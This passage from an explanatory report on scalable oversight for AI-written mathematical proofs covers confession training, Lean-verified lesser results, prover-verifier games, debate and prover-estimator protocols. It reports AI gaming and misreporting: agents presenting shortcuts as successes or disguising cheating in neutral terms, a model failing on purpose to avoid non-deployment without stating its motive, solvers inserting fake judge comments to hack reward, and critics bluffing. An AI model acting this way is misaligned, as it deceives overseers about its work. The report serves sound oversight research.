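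When confessions failed in OpenAI's tests, the model was almost always confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it seriously limits how much confessions can help with the flawed proof. If the model believes lemma 14 is correct, it will honestly report that the proof is complete.

How often models know about their faults seems to vary with the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs where they took one. In 59.3% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, and it may have been aware of the problem in others without saying so. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success, and confession training could help most in these cases. *Pressure, Context,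 and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared agents' reasoning with their reports and found that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing. However, neither study looked at proofs, and overlooking a gap in a long proof is very different from knowingly cheating on a test.

Barak and colleagues note that a model might also answer every question in its confession honestly but leave out a problem that none of the questions covers. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has no fixed structure, so it may reveal more. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although some of those tests concerned outside influences on the answer rather than misconduct. However, confessions work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

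Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the objective it had failed instead of saying it was unsure. On one test, the confessions appeared to get worse. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. These cases were borderline, but a developer would want to know the motive.

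Even a perfect confession does not correct the answer. Penalising every proof whose confession names a fault, in the hope of getting better proofs, would destroy the incentive to confess. In the algebra example, honesty gains the model 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 in confession reward. If admitting the error also made the model lose its reward of 1 for an approved proof, it would do better to deny the error. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this kind of training selects both for honest models that behave well and for dishonest models that behave badly. The developer can still use a confession to show a reader where to look, but if the reader's verdict then reduces the reward for that same proof, the model has the same reason not to confess.

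### Useful flags and blanket hedging

The counterexample to lemma 14 gives the developer one case with a known outcome. The correct confidence for that proof was low, and a good confession would have named lemma 14. The simplest correction is to fine-tune the model to write that confession, but this is honest only if the model could have known the lemma was in doubt. If it could not, the example teaches it to announce faults it cannot see. The developer can look for signs of doubt in the model's reasoning, or ask it several times to prove lemma 14 separately. If the model fails or contradicts itself, "I did not establish lemma 14" is a fair target, but "Lemma 14 is false" is fair only if the model could have found the counterexample.

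A useful flag for the flawed proof might read: "Lemma 14 is stated for every n, but the argument on page 22 covers only odd n. I checked n = 2 and n = 4 and have no proof for other even n. The main theorem depends on this lemma." This flag identifies the step, what is missing and what depends on it, and gives the reader something to test. A judge can also score it, because it could turn out to be wrong.

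A model can describe a fault specifically without admitting that it is one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that many agents disclosed their cheating only partly, using neutral terms such as "compatibility value" for a special case in their code without admitting that it broke the specification. The equivalent here would be to write that lemma 14 "adopts the standard convention for even n". A judge should give credit only if the model states plainly in its confession that the step fails to do what the proof needs.

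Blanket hedging is the opposite fault. "Some steps may contain errors and should be checked independently" is true of almost any forty-page proof. If the model attaches that warning to all 1,000 of its proofs, the chance that a proof with a warning is correct remains 30%. Readers can better decide where to spend their time if the model flags proofs selectively. Suppose it flags 60% of its wrong proofs and 10% of its correct ones. It then flags 450 proofs, of which 30 (7%) are correct. Of the 550 it doesn't flag, 270 (49%) are correct.

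Confession training could accidentally encourage blanket hedging. The judge rewards coverage of uncertainties and can rarely mark a vague warning as false. The model could then safely score well by listing many doubts, and readers would soon learn to skip the list. The Brier score offers some protection where outcomes are known, because a model that can tell which of its proofs are more likely to be correct scores worse if it states 30% confidence in all of them. For confessions, the developer can tell the judge to ignore any warning that would fit most proofs, and use the audited theorems to penalise flags on steps that the specialists found sound.

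The developer can also test for hedging on the open conjecture. A reader receives two of the model's attempts and their two confessions, with the lemma numbers and page references removed, and tries to match each confession to its attempt. If the reader does no better than chance, the confessions probably contain little that is specific to either proof. If the reader matches them easily, the confessions are specific, but the faults they describe may not be real.

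## Train toward a lesser answer that can be checked

In the example of a useful flag, the argument for lemma 14 covered only odd n. The developer could then ask for a smaller result, such as a proof of the conjecture for odd n alone, in a form that a program can verify. The conjecture would stay open for even n, but the developer would no longer need the students to grade the answer.

### What the developer gains

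When the students are the evaluators, the model can raise its approval rate by making its wrong proofs more convincing. A program that checks formal proofs has a t close to 1 and an f close to 0, so the approval rate is almost equal to p, and the model can raise it only by writing correct proofs more often. Out of 1,000 formal proofs with p = 0.3, the program approves about 300, nearly all of them correct, whereas most of the proofs the students approve are wrong.

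Each accepted proof also gives the developer a correct output to train toward, which abstention and confession never do. But the model has to solve the smaller question often enough to learn from its successes. If 1% of attempts at the full conjecture succeed, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success. If 30% of attempts at the odd case succeed, the chance is 94%.

Several lesser answers would suit the flawed proof.

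| Lesser answer | Example | What settles it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special case | The conjecture for odd n | A proof assistant | Even n |
| Weaker theorem | A weaker conclusion for every n | A proof assistant | The rest of the conclusion |
| Numerical bound | No counterexample below n = 10⁹ | A second program that repeats the search | All larger n |
| Verified steps | Formal proofs of 45 of the proof's 60 steps | A proof assistant | The other 15 steps, including lemma 14 |
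| Prediction | A search up to n = 10¹² will find no counterexample | The search, once somebody runs it | All larger n |

A proof assistant is a program in which people or models write a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core of the program checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean, the best-known example, has a keyword, "sorry", that lets a file compile with a gap in the proof. The false approval rate is therefore close to 0 only if the developer rejects proofs that use "sorry" or add their own axioms.

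A weaker theorem can be a major result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports a claimed proof by an OpenAI model that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies that there are none above 1/2, so it would remain open even if the proof is correct.

The model could offer to prove a weaker theorem, that the conjecture follows if lemma 14 holds. This theorem would be worthless because the reader has a counterexample to lemma 14, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. The model could prove it in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about the conjecture. The developer should therefore also ask for a proof that the assumptions can be true.

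Numerical bounds are easy to verify but can be weak evidence. Pólya's 1919 conjecture about how many prime factors numbers have first fails at 906,150,257, so a search up to 900 million would have found no counterexample.

Verified steps narrow down where an error could be. If the model gets each of 60 steps right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole proof has a 30% chance of being right. Once Lean has accepted 45 of the steps, that chance rises to 74%. The true figure is probably lower, because the model will tend to formalise the routine steps first, and a mistake is more likely to be in a step it could not formalise.

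A prediction gets its label from an event, so the model can't change the label by arguing persuasively. If the model assigns a 90% probability to a search finding no counterexample and the search finds one, its Brier score is 0.81, whatever the students thought of its reasoning. However, the label may arrive months late, and a model can predict correctly for the wrong reason. It can also choose predictions that nobody doubts, so the developer should ask for ones on which informed people disagree.

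### Prover-verifier games

Most mathematics is still written in prose, which a proof assistant can't check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the prose easier to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model wrote solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored them. Each round had three steps.

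1. The researchers collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and trained the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the large model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again from the original versions of both models.

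The sneaky solver finds errors that the verifier misses, and the next verifier trains on them. Ideally, the final verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful solver and rejects every wrong solution from any source. This is more demanding than a low f on ordinary mistakes, because the verifier must also reject wrong solutions from a model trained to mislead it.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. This model was the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as that training went on. When they judged the helpful solver's solutions, they became faster and more accurate with each round of the game. By the end, they could judge those solutions about as well as the original model's, which had learned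 from human-written mathematics. The game therefore kept solutions legible while accuracy rose, but it didn't make them easier to check than at the start.

The training also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original result at about 60% correct, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

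The game both helped and hurt people's ability to judge solutions. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solver's work in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer who runs the game should expect to produce a model that is good at misleading people as well as one that is easy to check.

The verifier's size mattered too. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the solver's size. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky solver could predict its mistakes.

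Kim and Lee try to make answers checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to solve problems. The translator learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in a version of the original game.

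This nearly removes the loss of accuracy, but the experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show that people find the translations easier to check. The models were also small and old, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator. Kim and Lee add that their version of the original game didn't let the model reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the 22.3%. Current models usually reason first, so they may lose less accuracy even without a translator.

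Neither method can train on the open conjecture, because both the verifier and the solver learn from problems whose answers are already known. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver only for convincing the verifier. They found no significant improvement in people's judgments, though the same design flaws affect that result. The developer would have to train on settled theorems and hope that the model also writes clearly about open conjectures.

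### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

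For those results, a complete Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but not that it is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. For example, OpenAI had earlier released ten results, each with a formal proof. Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

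Readers have to check the other 58%, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. It had already misjudged a proof that year. In February, it ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the answers are hard to establish as correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, at least five attempts were considered probably correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident in was wrong.

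On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate is probably higher because this figure includes only the faults people found quickly.

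Outside checking is far from complete. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the part without Lean proofs. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI arranged more outside help for a later result, a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists, two of whom proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are organising the checking. At the group's request, OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version.

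Readers have also struggled to follow the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof can settle whether the theorem in such a paper is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why.

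### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof may not support the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined a proof that OpenAI had released in September, before the 722 manuscripts. The proof is meant to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it delivers. The closest Lean theorem requires five more, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the written and Lean versions differ in both the bound and the argument.

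Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

In a much simpler demonstration from the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked it to write this argument in Lean, and it returned code that compiled because the model had used the correct factors.

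Suppose the developer approves a written proof whenever an AI translator turns it into Lean code that compiles. If the translator substitutes a valid proof of its own for 40% of the wrong written proofs, then f for the written proofs is 0.40, even though Lean checked the code correctly. A stronger translator would repair more of them and raise f further. The model would learn that it can write a careless argument for any theorem the translator can prove.

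The developer can avoid this by rewarding the model for the Lean proof and not using that label for the prose. If the prose matters, someone has to compare it with the code, lemma by lemma. That comparison would expose the fault in the flawed proof, because Lemma 14 is false and a complete Lean proof of the theorem must have changed or avoided it.

### Keeping the model to the question

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended conjecture. A definition might exclude the difficult cases, or the assumptions might contradict each other, which would make the theorem vacuously true. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, training will reward it for these errors.

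The remedy is to have a specialist write the statement before the model starts. Putting the conjecture and its definitions into Lean might take a day, and a second specialist could check that known examples satisfy the assumptions. That is a lot of work for one problem, but people then need to read only the statement, which may fill a page, rather than a proof that may run to thousands of lines.

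A model that can choose its question can also earn reward easily by choosing an easy one. Suppose it has a 95% chance of proving the conjecture for n = 3, a 30% chance for all odd n and a 2% chance for every n. If every verified theorem earns a reward of 1, the model does best by always attempting the case n = 3. It might then do the same in ordinary use and answer a hard request with an easy result.

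Rewarding coverage, meaning how much of the original question an answer settles, can change which result the model attempts. If the rewards for the three results are 1, 4 and 50, the expected rewards are 0.95, 1.20 and 1.00, and the model will attempt the odd case. But the developer has to estimate the model's chances of success accurately. If its real chance on the odd case is 20%, the expected reward for that case falls to 0.80, and the model does best by attempting the full conjecture, where it fails 98% of the time.

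Large rewards also require a very reliable evaluator. If the evaluator of the full conjecture approved only 3% of wrong proofs, a worthless proof would earn 0.03 × 50 = 1.50 on average, more than an honest attempt at the odd case. With the students as evaluators, it would earn 27.50. Coverage rewards are therefore safe only where f is almost exactly 0. A model rewarded for each verified step could also split routine steps into dozens of smaller ones, so the developer should fix the list of steps and their values in advance.

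A simpler approach would be to have the model propose several lesser questions, let a mathematician pick the most useful one, and reward only an answer to that question. The experiments with prover-verifier games fixed every question in advance, so they don't test what a model does when it can choose the question.

The model should also disclose what it left out. For the flawed proof, it could write: "You asked about every n. I proved the conjecture for odd n. My argument for even n depends on lemma 14, which I could not prove." A judge can check most of this by comparing two short statements, the one requested and the one proved. Disclosing the gap doesn't lower the model's reward, because the checker will find the same gap whether or not the model mentions it. The developer can therefore reject any answer that presents a partial result as complete, without creating the incentive to hide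 faults that would make a confession unreliable.

People outside a company can't easily judge coverage unless it publishes its questions and failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specific questions, and suggested the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this and hasn't published the prompts, although its advisory group had urged companies to disclose them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

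### Tasks with nothing to check

Mathematics is unusually suited to this approach. Kirchner and colleagues note that people can recognise a face but can hardly explain how they do it in words that someone else could check. Grading an essay against a rubric doesn't make the judgment checkable, because a judge can be fooled on each criterion. If developers train only on what a program can verify, models may improve quickly at formal proofs but hardly at all at deciding which theorems are worth proving.

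Sometimes a fuzzy task has a part that can be checked. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of applying a small model's honesty results to a larger one, an AI could predict the larger model's score, and someone could then run the test to check the prediction. This would show whether the score carries over, but not whether the test measures honesty, which is the harder part. For that part, the developer still has to rely on abstention, referral or stated confidence, or find an evaluator who can judge the whole answer.

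## Use labels from debate and assisted judging

When nobody can judge a whole answer unaided, the developer can try to help the evaluators. The graduate students approve 55% of wrong proofs when they read alone, but they might approve far fewer if another model pointed them to the weak steps. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help a weaker evaluator judge a stronger model's work. The help should raise t, lower f or both.

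### Critique

In the simplest method, one model writes the proof and another, the critic, lists possible flaws in it. The students read both and judge whether the proof is correct. Their verdict is the label, and it determines the writer's reward. The developer can use a critic that hasn't been trained for the task, or reward the critic whenever the students confirm a flaw it listed.

Like confession training, the method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the critic names a real flaw in half of the wrong proofs that the students would approve on their own, and the students confirm 80% of those flaws. Then f falls to 0.55 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33. Suppose the critic also raises false objections to 30% of the correct proofs, and the students believe 20% of those objections. Then t falls to 0.85 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.80. The difference t − f rises from 0.30 to 0.47,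 and the share of approved proofs that are correct rises from 40% to 51%.

A bad critic can make the labels worse. If it objected to every proof, right or wrong, and the students believed it half the time, t and f would both halve, so t − f would fall to 0.15.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps working as models improve depends on whether their skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their answers.

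### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue against each other. Two models see the question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The judge's decision is the label, and the winner gains as much as the loser loses.

The case for debate is that the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. OpenAI describes how debaters can narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that a person can settle. In a debate over the flawed proof, the critic might say that lemma 14 is false. The writer cites the argument on page 22, and the critic replies that it works only for odd n. The writer says it also works for n = 6, and a student can check that case in a few minutes. If a proof has 1,024 steps and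 each exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges leave a single step.

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. If both debaters played perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class of problems whose written solutions the judge could check alone.

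The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never errs on the final small claim. It does not show whether training would produce such debaters. For that, Irving and colleagues rely on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

### Decomposition and recursive reward modelling

The developer could instead split the evaluation into parts. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, people first train models on small evaluation tasks that they can judge themselves. These tasks might include checking whether a cited theorem establishes what the proof needs and whether a lemma follows from the two before it. The students then judge the whole proof with the help of these assistants' findings, and their verdict is the label. Each assistant is rewarded for judging its own task correctly, and the writer is rewarded according to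 the students' verdict. A reward model trained on many such labels can then assist with harder evaluations.

Guan and Hou (2026) point out in *When Debate Fails* that the method still needs ground truth at the lowest level and can pass errors upwards. Suppose the students approve a proof only if the assistants approve all of its 60 steps. If the assistants approve a correct step 98% of the time, a correct proof passes with probability 0.98⁶⁰, so t is only 0.30. If they also approve a wrong step 20% of the time, a proof with a single wrong step passes 6% of the time, and t − f is 0.24, which is worse than the students managed alone. If the assistants instead approve 99.5% of correct steps, t − f rises to 0.59. Assistants therefore need to be very accurate before a long chain of their verdicts is useful.

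In a debate, the critic chooses which of the 60 steps to dispute, so nobody has to check them all, but the critic does need to know where the mistake is.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing where it goes wrong. For example, the critic might notice that the forty-page proof would, with small changes, also prove a statement known to be false. Some lemma must fail, but if the critic cannot tell which of the 60 it is, a guess will be right one time in 60, and the critic will usually attack a sound lemma and lose the debate.

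This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest one would have to factor the number to identify which. A widely used form of encryption is secure only because factoring is so hard.

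One remedy is to make the writer set out its full argument in steps that a person can judge. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and others does this, but it loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the full argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol has two players, a prover and an estimator. It lets the honest side say that something is probably wrong without saying what.

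1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

If the prover names the direction correctly, it gains reward equal to the size of the estimator's error, and otherwise it loses that amount. In every round but the last, the estimator's next set of probabilities replaces the human verdict, so the estimator also loses reward by contradicting itself. The prover gets more reward when its answer agrees with the estimator's overall estimate. The prover's total reward acts as the label, and the judge never declares a winner.

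Suppose the prover splits the flawed proof into four parts, and neither player can tell which one contains the mistake. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being correct but says that the proof as a whole fails. If the prover says that 75% is too low for some part, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the mistake.

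The paper proves that an estimator can always do this, and with effort not much greater than the prover's if there are few subclaims. Each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's effort by about eight, so the prover must split its argument into only a few parts at a time.

For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones.

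A mathematical proof fails if any part fails, so its ρ equals the number of parts. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times it splits the argument. Splitting a 64-lemma proof into four parts, three times over, guarantees 1/256, and the estimator's errors must be smaller than that for the reward to be informative. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to the flawed proof, in which everything depends on one lemma.

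The paper's history shows how hard such checking is. An earlier version had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they are now co-authors.

Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game, using questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice. But the prover hardly changed during training, and it often proposed subclaims that had little to do with the claim it was splitting. The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how capable debaters would respond to the same incentives.

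### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The early successes of debate came from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. The experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that is wrong half the time.

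*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts two 2024 studies that show how much the hidden story mattered. Khan and colleagues hid the story from human and AI judges and found that debate helped both, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks in which nothing was hidden. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. The flawed proof is like the tasks with nothing hidden, because the students already have all forty pages.

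Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. All have known answers. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. Each then makes two statements, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

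Each judge's score is a macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. F1 combines how often the verdict is right when a judge gives it with how many of the answers that deserve the verdict receive it. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. A reader who approved all 1,000 proofs would score 0.23, and the students would score 0.57.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
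|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

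Debate helped three of the five pairs. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

In the three pairs that improved, false approvals, the more useful error to reduce, fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. But if the students' f fell from 0.55 to 0.45, only 45% of the proofs they approved would be correct.

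The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two pairs did not improve. In one, the critic was slightly worse than a judge who saw only the solution, and in the other it was just 0.7 points better. The debaters in every pair were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this did not predict which pairs would improve.

The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. Judges in the three successful pairs nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge mostly stopped doing so once there was a critic, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Neither condition was met in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either one would be enough alone.

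The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the code problems. On this evidence, the developer could ask for a single critique instead of a full debate. The critic in these experiments could also agree with the proposer, so it was more like a reviewer than an opponent.

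The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, so the critic may miss the same errors as the judge. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this in the comments on that account and plan to mix families.

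### Training debaters against a weak judge

These experiments measured the labels without training anything on them. Training gives both sides a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early positive result, in which judges became more accurate as the debaters trained. But the debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions and didn't produce their own solutions.

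In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model supplies the reward. The model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic and wrote a short case against each solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

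Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. The judge's evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, while the baseline peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that model and the baseline's peak. The lack of a decline matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer working on open conjectures cannot measure accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

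The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply nearly restored its accuracy to the level it had reached with the stronger judge. A rebuttal may therefore be worth adding when the critic has learned to bluff, even though rebuttals made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' untrained debaters.

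Kenton and colleagues also found that reward on new problems kept pace with reward on the training problems much better when the reward came from the AI judge than when it came from the true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. This is discouraging for open problems, because if they are right, the tricks a model learns for exploiting the judge on settled theorems will carry over easily to an open conjecture.

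In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw more exploitation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. Accuracy on new problems rose throughout. Debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on the true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the game, it also learned to call a solution correct at first, then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

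The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on the difference between t and f, and a critic that condemns everything lowers both. So a debate can provide a useful training signal even when its verdict on any single proof is nearly worthless.

The two studies' results may differ because of the problems they used. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to make them difficult. The order of turns probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Wells and colleagues report results from a single random seed and describe them as preliminary.

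Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* that improving the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference. They imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping those that did best with the judge. This method can only select from what a model already writes, whereas real training can teach a solver new tricks that perhaps only a critic that is also learning can keep up with.

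### Human and AI judges

Most of these experiments used AI judges because training needs thousands of quick verdicts. Carro and colleagues compared AI judges with people, collecting 507 human judgments across five conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

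People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, where they questioned a single model, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

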